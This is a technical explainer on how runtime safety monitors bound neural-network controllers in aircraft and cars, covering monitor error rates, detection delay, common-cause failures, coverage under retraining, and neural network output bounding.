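# How a safety monitor can bound an AI controller: modelling its outputs or relying on its own error reports

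## What a safety monitor does and why a learned controller makes its job harder

A safety monitor watches a control system while it runs and triggers a safe response when it classifies a command or situation as unsafe. The component it watches is the controller, which turns sensor data into commands for a physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, that control engineers call the plant. The safe response, called the fallback, can be a simpler controller, a limited version of the command, or a stop.

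For most of the history of automatic control, people designed controllers from a specification and could explain each part. Many newer controllers are neural networks trained on data, and nobody can explain those part by part. The monitor still needs a way to recognise a bad command. Its designers can build in a model of how the controller's outputs depend on its inputs, or they can rely on the controller to report its own errors. Both are hard to do well, and some designs try to avoid needing either.

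### A taxiing aircraft

One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, described in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020). Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built it under a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the painted centreline, and steering control acts on that estimate. The network and steering control together make up the controller, and the aircraft is the plant.

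The monitor relies mostly on other evidence. When GPS is available and accurate enough, the monitor integrates its velocity signal to track the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Otherwise, a conventional computer-vision routine uses edge and pattern detection to find the painted line. If that fails too, the monitor integrates accelerations from the inertial sensors. A contingency manager turns the best available estimate into one of three orders: normal, slow or halt. Slow and halt are the fallback. The slow order is included because an aircraft would be of little use if it halted on the runway whenever the monitor detected a possible problem. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover a good estimate.

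Cofer's team then deliberately used badly trained networks. The monitor intervened when a network trained only on morning images ran at four in the afternoon, and when one trained only on afternoon images ran at noon. These were individual demonstration runs with no reported failure rates, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often it does.

A monitor is needed partly because the network itself is hard to verify. Under DO-178C, the guidance document for aircraft software, developers must show that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else. One check for unintended behaviour is structural coverage, in which testers run the tests they derived from the requirements and look for code that no test exercised. Testers learn very little from this check on a neural network, because nearly every input runs through the same few lines of arithmetic and the behaviour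 depends on trained weights that nobody can trace back to a requirement. In 2020, Cofer proposed accepting that the network may behave unexpectedly and building an architecture that prevents unexpected behaviour from affecting safety.

### The switching arrangement

The idea of using a verifiable component to guard an unverifiable one predates the current interest in neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the Simplex architecture, which grew out of the need to replace control software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. The standard protection was to run copies of the program on several computers and take the majority output, but this fails during an upgrade. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the change has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority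 and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex lets the new software drive the plant while a trusted safety controller stands ready to take over. The handover depends on the plant's observed state. Sha and colleagues separate operational states from mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs, and call all remaining states hazardous. They also distinguish safety specifications, which exclude the mishap states, from performance specifications such as response time and tracking error. Neither the handover nor these definitions depend on the controllers' internal states. For a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control software. They report that the control could get better but not worse.

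A trained network can replace the new software with little change to the rest of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this design, called run-time assurance. The controller proposes a command $u_{des}$, and the monitor checks the plant's state and the proposed command for an imminent violation of a safety boundary. If it finds one, decision logic switches to the command $u_b$ of a backup controller; otherwise, the proposed command goes through. In some versions the main controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed, while in others the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds.

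The main controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues count this as run-time assurance because the mechanism does not depend on the inner structure of whatever is flying the aircraft.

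Hobbs and colleagues also explain that the safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller because verifiers can ignore the performance objectives, which account for most of the complexity. The safety argument gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain or replace the controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that although run-time assurance raises confidence in a system, developers still need some confidence in the controller to begin with.

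A simple monitor can also reduce development costs, because engineers can then develop the complex function it checks to a less strict standard. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical split for conventional systems, with level A for a simple monitor and level C for the complex function behind it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the much older control laws of the 747. The saving depends on the monitor being simple, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that it will be when the complex function is a neural network.

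ASTM International, a standards organisation, now has an aviation standard for this arrangement. The first edition, F3269-17, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The title of the current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops both restrictions. The current edition offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual process in which developers assess the risk of each component's failure and show before service that the component meets its safety objectives. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study funded jointly by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines the same substitution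 on a notional electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

### Actual behaviour, required behaviour and the safe set

For a conventional function, engineers use the requirements to decide what the monitor should check. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, gives the example of a fuel management system. The monitor tracks the system's inputs and outputs, and perhaps its internal state, and checks that they satisfy critical properties that engineers derived from the requirements.

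A learned function may have no conventional requirements to derive a monitor's checks from. Alves and colleagues note that developers turn to machine learning when they cannot effectively write the desired behaviour as explainable logic without drawing on data. On the taxiway, "stay on the centreline" is a good requirement for the aircraft, but nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels should produce the estimate "1.2 metres left of the line". A monitor can still check partial requirements, such as that the estimate is a number and does not exceed the width of the airport. These checks will catch gross faults but miss an estimate that is plausible and wrong. Fenn and colleagues make the same point about range checks, which may be necessary and still fail to establish that an output is safe in its context.

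Here, $x$ is the situation, including what the sensors receive, and $f(x)$ is the command the controller issues.

- The **actual behaviour** is $f$ itself, what the controller does for each input.
- The **required behaviour** is what the controller ought to do in each situation. Call it $r(x)$.
- The **safe set** $S(x)$ contains the commands that are acceptable in that situation, in the sense that the plant can still avoid harm after executing them.

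The monitor has to decide whether $f(x)$ lies in $S(x)$, and complete knowledge of $f$ is not enough to do that. Suppose the engineers had a table listing the morning-trained network's steering command for every possible image. They would know exactly what the network does with a four o'clock image. They would not know from the table whether the aircraft is really where the network estimates it to be, which is a question about $r$, or whether the resulting turn takes a wheel off the pavement, which depends on the speed, the brakes and the width of the taxiway.

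The required behaviour also differs from the safe set, and Simplex relies on that difference. For example, a steering command that leaves the aircraft half a metre off the line is wrong but harmless. Sha illustrates the approach with a programmer who has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified checker can confirm in a single pass that the fast program's output is in order, while other verified code prevents the fast program from altering the items. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. This works because the requirement for sorting is complete and easy to check. Control requirements are usually harder to check, since it may be impossible to determine whether a given command is correct. Sha argues that a command of unknown correctness is still safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the stability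 margin, the region from which the simple controller can keep the plant stable.

Working out the safe set is its own piece of engineering, and it involves the fallback as much as the controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that violate no constraint now from the smaller set from which the system can go on satisfying the constraints for all time. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is not safe. If the fallback is braking with deceleration $a$, and the obstacle is a distance $d$ ahead, then the speed $v$ is safe only when

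$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}.$$

With $a$ = 2 metres per second squared and $d$ = 4 metres, the limit is 4 metres per second. The formula does not include $f$, and weaker brakes shrink the safe set even if the controller stays the same.

### Transfer functions, strict and loose

Engineers who talk about knowing what a controller does often speak of its transfer function. In control theory this is an exact object, and it exists for linear time-invariant systems: systems in which the response to a sum of inputs equals the sum of the separate responses, and in which the response does not depend on when the input arrives. For such a system, starting from rest, the transfer function $G(s)$ is the Laplace transform of the output divided by the Laplace transform of the input. (The Laplace transform rewrites a function of time as a function of a variable $s$, and turns linear differential equations into algebra.)

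A standard example is the first-order system

$$G(s) = \frac{K}{\tau s + 1}, \qquad K, \tau > 0,$$

which is another way of writing $\tau \dot{y} + y = Ku$. The output $y$ drifts towards $K$ times the input $u$, and $\tau$ sets how sluggishly. Suppose now that the input never exceeds $U$ in magnitude. Starting from rest, the solution is

$$y(t) = \int_0^t \frac{K}{\tau}\, e^{-(t-r)/\tau}\, u(r)\, dr,$$

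and therefore

$$|y(t)| \le KU\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right) \le KU.$$

Two numbers settle the matter for every possible input signal within the limit, including signals nobody has ever tried. (The bound is this tidy because the exponential never changes sign. A system that oscillates can overshoot, and its worst case can exceed its steady-state gain times $U$.)

This makes a transfer function attractive to someone designing a monitor. If a steering system has $K = 2$ and steering angles up to 12 degrees are safe at the current speed, the monitor only has to check that the input stays within 6 degrees, without looking at the output. Even in this ideal case, the safe set has to come from outside the transfer function, because $K$ and $\tau$ describe only the system's actual behaviour. Here, the 12-degree limit came from the tyres and the taxiway.

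A neural network has no description of this kind because it is not linear. One of its most common building blocks passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. It outputs 1 for an input of 1, and 0 for an input of −1. For the sum of those inputs, which is 0, a linear system would have to output 1, but this block outputs 0. A camera network stacks a great many such blocks and applies them to thousands of pixel values, so its response around one image is a poor guide to its response around another. The weights completely determine the network's exact input-output function, but there is no short summary of that function, like $K$ and $\tau$, from which a useful bound follows for all inputs.

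Fenn and colleagues nevertheless refer to the "transfer function" of a function built on machine learning. They don't define the term, but they mean roughly the way the function's outputs depend on its inputs. This report uses the term in that loose sense from here on.

### The choice between a model and a self-report

The choice comes from their analysis of older aviation designs. In the design called active-monitor parallel, a separate monitor checks a complex function and disconnects its output or marks it invalid. In the simplest form, the monitor's designers know the function's transfer function well enough for the monitor to tell from the inputs whether the output would be valid. The backup parallel design has no separate monitor, so the complex function has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert a backup.

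Fenn and colleagues then combine the two designs, so that a monitor switches from a learned function to a conventionally assured backup. They say this requires either a monitor that includes enough of the learned function's transfer function to act when, for example, inputs are out of bounds, or a learned function that can report its own errors or loss of function.

How much the model must contain depends on what counts as knowing enough about the controller. In a simple case, engineers find in testing that the taxiing network does badly in low light, so the monitor triggers the fallback when the light is low. This requires knowing where the network performs badly, but not predicting any particular output. In a more demanding case, engineers compute a guaranteed range for the output over a whole set of inputs and compare that range with the safe set. Both approaches loosely count as knowledge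 of the transfer function, but they differ enormously in how much work they take and what they guarantee.

A self-report can likewise be anything from a confidence score to a written admission of a mistake. It gives the controller's own estimate of whether $f(x)$ has strayed from $r(x)$. Fenn and colleagues are sceptical. They know of only limited evidence that systems with learned components include self-diagnosis, in perception for example, and they expect loss of function to remain easier to detect than erroneous function. The morning-trained network keeps producing output in the afternoon, so its errors are harder to notice than a complete stop would be.

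The choice between modelling the controller's outputs and relying on its error reports applies to the combined design, in which the monitor receives the controller's inputs. Fenn and colleagues do not claim that it applies to all monitors, and they describe variants that relax it. A monitor that checks the controller's outputs against fixed criteria needs no transfer function, but someone has to define a safe output, which is hard if the monitor has no access to the inputs that produced it. Another variant gives the monitor its own sensors to detect conditions that engineers already know degrade the network.

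The taxiing aircraft also mostly avoids the choice between modelling the controller's outputs and relying on its error reports. Its GPS and inertial estimates would work equally well if a different network or a pilot were steering. Cofer's concern about such monitors is instead whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network itself.

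## How reliable and how independent the monitor must be

A monitor must meet the same four requirements whether it works from a model of the controller's outputs or from the controller's own error reports. It must miss few unsafe cases, raise few false alarms, and act early enough for the fallback to work. It must also tend not to fail in the same situations as the controller. This last requirement is the hardest to test, because a good controller rarely fails and so gives engineers few failures to learn from.

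### The risk that remains with a monitor in place

Alves and colleagues combine missed detections and false alarms in one formula. They were considering an aircraft with one pilot instead of two and more automation than today's, and their monitor watches the whole aircraft rather than a single component. They define risk as the cost of a failure times its frequency, and the total per unit of time satisfies

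$$\text{risk} \le c_1 \times (F_A \times P_{M1}) + c_2 \times P_{M2}.$$

The first term covers dangerous failures that the monitor does not catch. $F_A$ is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and its automation, gets into a potentially unsafe condition. $P_{M1}$ is the probability that the monitor fails to detect this, and $c_1$ is the cost when both happen. The second term covers false alarms. $P_{M2}$ is the probability that the monitor signals danger when there is none, and $c_2$ is the cost of a false alarm.

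Since $c_1$ may be the loss of the aircraft, Alves and colleagues want $F_A \times P_{M1}$ to be around one in a billion per hour. Current aircraft achieve this partly because two pilots catch problems and the automation is conservative. The new design weakens both protections, but better automation might also prevent some pilot errors, so nobody knows how large a shortfall the monitor must make up. Alves and colleagues suggest that $P_{M1}$ should be at most 0.1, but admit that they have no firm basis for this number.

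A monitor that misses one failure in ten makes the aircraft only ten times safer, so without the monitor the aircraft would have to fail no more than once in 100 million hours.

Alves and colleagues allow one false alarm per aircraft per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so $P_{M2}$ is roughly 0.0001 per hour. They recommend assigning $c_2$ a fairly high value even though the pilot can override a warning, because pilots who get used to false warnings may ignore a real one. If the aircraft fails once in 100 million hours and the monitor catches nine failures in ten, their target still allows about 11,000 false alarms for every real one.

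They call these two targets a demanding combination. The obvious way to miss fewer failures is to make the monitor more conservative, but that causes more false alarms.

A figure like 0.1 also needs to be justified. Rushby's *Reliability of Monitored Systems* explains why software can have a failure probability at all. A bug always causes a failure when the software meets the circumstances that trigger it, but those circumstances arrive at random. The same circumstances may trigger bugs in two programs, so engineers can't simply multiply the programs' failure rates to find how often both fail.

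Alves and colleagues get round this by asking how likely it is that the monitor has no faults at all. Let $q$ be the probability that it contains some fault in the way it checks its property. If it has none, it catches every violation of that property. If it has one, assume the worst, which is that it misses every violation the controller causes. Then

$$P(\text{controller fails and monitor misses}) \le F_A \times q.$$

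If we are 90% confident that the monitor is perfect, then $q = 0.1$, which supports the target for $P_{M1}$ without any assumption about which situations are hard for which component. The argument still assumes that the estimates of $F_A$ and $q$ are independent of each other, and Alves and colleagues suggest using conservative values to account for any dependence.

The argument works best for a very simple monitor. It would be hard to claim 90% confidence that a monitor containing its own trained network is perfect. Perfection also means only that the monitor checks its chosen property correctly. For example, a monitor that perfectly checks whether the steering angle is below 12 degrees won't detect that the aircraft is on the wrong taxiway.

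### Trading missed detections against false alarms

Many monitors compute a measure of risk and trigger the fallback when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. To reduce both, the monitor needs better information or a better way of using it.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an ideal monitor, which judges risk as well as its observations allow. The paper notes that even this monitor can be wrong, because its observations don't fully reveal the state of the system. It also defines cautious monitors, which never rate the risk lower than the ideal monitor would. They err on the side of intervening, which leads to false alarms.

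Engineers also have to decide what counts as an error, because a near miss is not clearly safe or unsafe. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) assigns each sequence of observations a risk, defined as the probability that the system is in an unsafe state given those observations. It then uses separate risk thresholds for missed alarms and false alarms. A monitor's published error rates therefore depend on these thresholds as well as on the monitor.

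False-alarm rates also depend on whether they are measured per check or per hour. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it is wrong on one safe check in 10,000, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. To meet the target of 0.0001 per hour, it could be wrong on only about three checks in a billion, assuming that each wrong check counts as a separate alarm. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor whose false-alarm probability stays below a chosen limit over all its checks together, rather than at each one. (A supermartingale certificate is a mathematical function that must fall on average as a random system runs, which proves the system safe.) The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the paper supports the monitor's overall accuracy with experiments.

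Designers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. On Cofer's taxiing aircraft, the monitor could order the aircraft to slow down before ordering it to halt, which reduces $c_2$ without changing $P_{M2}$. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same reasoning to scoring monitors. It penalises both missed errors and unnecessary interventions, on the grounds that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available.

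### Detecting the problem in time

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback. For a vehicle that brakes with deceleration $a$ for an obstacle at distance $d$, the highest safe speed was $\sqrt{2ad}$, but that formula assumed that braking starts at once. If $T$ seconds pass first, the vehicle travels $vT$ before it begins to slow, so the condition becomes

$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le -aT + \sqrt{a^2T^2 + 2ad}.$$

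With $a$ = 2 metres per second squared and $d$ = 4 metres, the limit is 4 metres per second with no delay, about 3.1 with a half-second delay and about 2.5 with a one-second delay. A slower monitor shrinks the safe set even if it makes no errors.

The delay has several parts. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) derives a limit for monitors that check whether a robot's software is connected as designed. If a violation starts at time $a$ and persists, the monitor reports it by

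$$t_{\text{report}} - a \le \delta + h + \eta,$$

where $\delta$ is how long the violation must persist before the monitor's data reflect it, $h$ is the longest gap between samples, and $\eta$ is the time taken to report the result. The limit holds only if the monitor is already sampling and receives complete information once things have been stable for $\delta$. Without complete information there is no finite limit, since the monitor could go on classifying a missing connection as unknown indefinitely. In the paper's example, the monitor runs on a five-second cycle, plus the time its queries take. That may be fine for finding a disconnected software component, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds.

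How long a monitor can safely be wrong depends on how close the plant already is to danger. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sorts a vehicle's situations into levels of risk. In its example, a monitor can misjudge a situation at the "safer" level for two cycles before the vehicle violates its safe-distance rule. At the "safe" level it can be wrong for one cycle, and at the "unsafe" level it must be right every time. If the monitor samples four times more slowly, it may miss the change from "safer" to "safe" and hand over to the trusted controller too late. The sampling interval must also be short enough for the most demanding combination of speed and acceleration in the operating domain.

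A monitor therefore has to be designed around its worst-case computing time rather than its average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a vehicle within one metre of its path. A safe region computed in advance is quick to use but overly conservative, because it has to hold in every context, while computing one during operation takes time. The paper combines the two approaches. Its method adds 0.028 milliseconds on average to a control period of 50 milliseconds, but the worst case observed was 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times longer. Although that still fits within the period, the paper treats the gap as something to investigate. A safety argument would need an upper limit that holds in general, not just the worst case seen so far.

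Reducing a monitor's false alarms can use up the safety margin that the fallback needs, and so can delay in the monitor's estimates. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile-phone networks, describes a monitor that estimates the state of the network from a window of past measurements, so its estimate is always slightly out of date. Tuning the monitor for a given false-alarm rate also makes it trigger later, closer to the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover.

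### Kaczmarek's bound

Kaczmarek combines a monitor's error rates and delay into a single guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of failure over a finite period, in *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026). Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a noisy sensor with measured rates of missed detections and false alarms and a measured distribution of detection delays. Al-Eryani considers the result the strongest existing statement of the run-time assurance guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

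A much simpler calculation, which is not Kaczmarek's, illustrates how measured rates can produce a limit of this kind. Suppose that at most $n$ hazards arise during the period. For each one, the monitor misses it with probability at most $p$, or detects it too late with probability at most $l$. If the fallback always works when the alarm comes in time, then

$$P(\text{at least one hazard gets through}) \le n(p + l).$$

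With invented values of 50 hazards, $p$ = 0.001 and $l$ = 0.003, the limit is 20%. Three quarters of it comes from late detections, so halving the miss rate would lower it much less than halving late alarms. The limit also grows with $n$ and is no longer useful once it exceeds 100%, so the period has to be finite.

Kaczmarek's bound assumes that the monitor's errors occur at random and at a measurable rate. Al-Eryani objects that an attacker who manipulates the monitor's measurements has no error rate. Even without an attacker, the measured rates must be the ones that apply in operation and must describe the monitor alone. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* reports a 92% mission success rate under combined faults for an agent with a run-time safety supervisor. That figure describes the agent and its supervisor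 together, so it couldn't serve as the supervisor's detection rate.

### When the controller and monitor fail together

The most important rate is the share of controller failures that the monitor misses. Suppose a controller issues an unsafe command in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and its monitor misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command gets through in 1 of every 10 million situations.

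Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures also blind the monitor, perhaps because both use the same camera and low sun dazzles it. The monitor misses all of those failures and 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

$$10^{-4} \times \left(0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10^{-3}\right) \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The total is about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. If engineers made the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures, the total would fall by less than 1%. To keep the total within twice the independent figure, they would need to ensure that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the controller's failures blinded the monitor.

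Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If the engineers test the monitor in good light on unsafe commands they constructed themselves, they will measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The miss rate on the controller's real failures is about 1 in 10, but the controller fails so rarely that it takes a million situations to collect 100 real failures.

Removing shared parts doesn't solve the whole problem, because some situations are hard for both components. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is fog 1% of the time. In fog, the controller fails in 0.9% of situations and the monitor misses 9% of failures. In clear weather, the controller fails in 0.001% of situations and the monitor misses 0.01% of failures. Averaged over all weather, these rates come to the same 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as before. Even if the components share nothing and their failures are independent within each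 kind of weather, they fail together in about 8 of every million situations, which is 80 times the result of multiplying the averages.

Alves and colleagues require their monitor's failures to be independent of everything else on the aircraft, and they want it to have a different design and physically separate hardware. They leave open whether a different design, for learned components, means different algorithms, training data, objectives or network architectures. A confidence score that the controller computes about itself is the least independent kind of monitor, since it can share all of the controller's faults.

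### Why more training can make the monitor worse

Even a monitor with its own sensor and no learned parts can depend on the controller. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a monitor's coverage, the share of the controller's would-be crashes that it prevents, stays the same as the controller improves.

If a monitor's coverage stayed the same for every controller, engineers could measure it once. They could then estimate the vehicle's accident rate with each new controller by measuring how often the controller creates a hazard and multiplying that rate by the share of hazards the monitor fails to stop. This would take far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the complete vehicle.

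Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved five versions of it at different stages of training. The network handled everything from perception to steering and braking. The monitor used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and conventional code rather than machine learning. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate the speed of objects ahead and braked if the car was getting too close to them.

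Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. It drove them first without the monitor, and each run ended at the destination or in a crash. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs with the monitor running. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. If the monitor could have braked at any time, a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard they wanted to test.

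The fifth version crashed less often than the second when driving alone. With the monitor, it crashed more often in all four traffic conditions.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
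| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The difference is tiny in default traffic. It is largest with twice as many vehicles, where the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor but 18% more with it. Averaged over all the traffic conditions, the fifth version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. A prediction that assumed coverage stayed at the second version's level would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

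The monitor reduced crashes for every version, and the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. But the experiment couldn't have shown the monitor doing harm, because its design excluded accidents the monitor might cause, such as rear-end collisions after hard braking. False alarms were also frequent, occurring in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.5% averages one false alarm every 20 seconds of driving, though the alarms may well come in bursts.

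All five cars came from a single course of training and were far too dangerous for a real road. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, so a safety argument can't assume that it won't. They don't claim that it is common or that the numbers carry over to real vehicles.

Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards and the monitor stops 90% of them, leaving 10 accidents. After more training, the controller creates only 40 hazards, but the monitor stops only 70% of them, leaving 12 accidents. The retrained system would be safer only if the monitor stopped more than 75% of its hazards.

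Coverage falls because it is an average over the hazards that a particular controller creates. For example, a monitor might always stop one kind of hazard and never stop another. Before training, the controller creates 90 hazards of the first kind and 10 of the second; after training, it creates 28 and 12. Eliminating hazards that the monitor could already stop lowers its coverage without causing any accidents. Accidents increase only if the controller also creates more of the hazards that the monitor misses, as it does here with 12 instead of 10. It might do this by learning bold manoeuvres or driving faster.

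After retraining a controller, engineers need to know which kinds of hazard have become more common as well as whether the total has fallen. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component, which is much more work than testing them separately. They also suggest that training the controller on the monitor's alerts might make the problem worse, by teaching it to avoid only the hazards that the monitor can detect. The templates for safety arguments that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory include a separate one for systems that change over time.

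A formula in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) shows how a change in the hazards weakens a statistical guarantee. The designers calibrate a monitor on $n$ examples and choose a target miss rate $\delta$. The probability of a missed detection is then at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the distribution of faults in operation and the distribution the calibration data came from. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With a target of 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% if the faults have not changed. In the driving experiment, coverage fell from 75% to 60% when the number of vehicles was doubled. Ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance between the hazards in the two versions must therefore have been at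 least 0.15. A distance of 0.15 would raise the 6% limit to 21%. Engineers can recalibrate after each round of training, but they need new failures to do so, and a better controller takes longer to produce them.

These results seem to conflict with Hobbs and colleagues' claim that engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the safety argument. That claim holds if the monitor and fallback can keep the plant safe whatever the controller does. The lidar monitor could not, and its coverage was only an average for one controller at a time.

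*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) states what a guarantee would need in order to survive retraining. The "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, which here means the controller. Let $\mathcal{G}^*$ be a class of possible controllers and $C$ the event that the safety argument made at design time is valid. The paper requires that

$$\sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}^*} P_G(\text{not } C) \le \eta,$$

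so that the risk stays below $\eta$ for the worst controller in the class. Engineers could then retrain the controller without redoing the argument, as long as the new version still belonged to the class. The paper takes this condition as an assumption, and the engineers would have to establish it for their own system. For a monitor that relies on self-reports, they would have to show that no controller in the class could be confidently wrong too often.

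## Computing what a neural network can output

The most demanding way to model a controller's outputs is to prove, before deployment, that they stay within a limit. The proof applies to a stated set of inputs, such as every combination of position and speed within given ranges. It yields a sound bound, a range certain to contain every output the network can produce for those inputs. If the whole range lies in the safe set, the outputs are safe for all of those inputs, including any that were never tested.

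The weights completely determine the outputs, so the bound can be calculated. The calculation is difficult because of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, depending on the sign of its input, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers, the programs that search for proofs, can't check these patterns one at a time. They start with approximations that are quick to compute and may make the bound too wide but never too narrow.

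A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, so its true range is $[0, 1]$. Suppose $y$ is a steering angle in degrees and any angle up to 1.5 is safe. The network is then safe for all these inputs, and the verifier has to prove this from the network's arithmetic.

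### Interval propagation

The simplest method replaces every number with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. To subtract one range from another, the verifier subtracts opposite endpoints: $[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\, b - c]$.

1. Both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$, so $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$.
2. The ReLUs cut off the negative part, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0, 1]$.
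3. Adding these ranges puts $y$ in $[0, 2]$.

This bound is sound but twice as wide as it should be. The sum could reach 2 only if $h_1$ and $h_2$ were both 1, which is impossible because one requires $x_1$ to be the larger input and the other requires $x_2$ to be. Interval arithmetic loses this connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$, a flaw known as the dependency problem. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) gives the simplest case: subtracting the range $[a, b]$ from itself yields $[a - b,\, b - a]$, although any number minus itself is zero.

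Interval propagation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. But an upper bound of 2 on the steering angle is too loose to show that the angle stays below 1.5, and in a deep network the bounds get looser layer after layer.

### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Let $z = x_1 - x_2$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. The graph of $\max(0, z)$ is a line with a bend at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$,

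$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, it gives $h_1 \le (1 + z)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1 - z)/2$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $z$ cancels and $y \le 1$, which is the true maximum of $y$.

The lower bound depends on the slope $\lambda$, which the verifier may choose separately for each ReLU. Equal slopes give $y \ge 0$. A slope of 1 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$ gives $y \ge z$, which guarantees only that $y$ is at least −1. Both bounds are sound, but the first is much more useful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which tunes its bounds automatically by gradient ascent.

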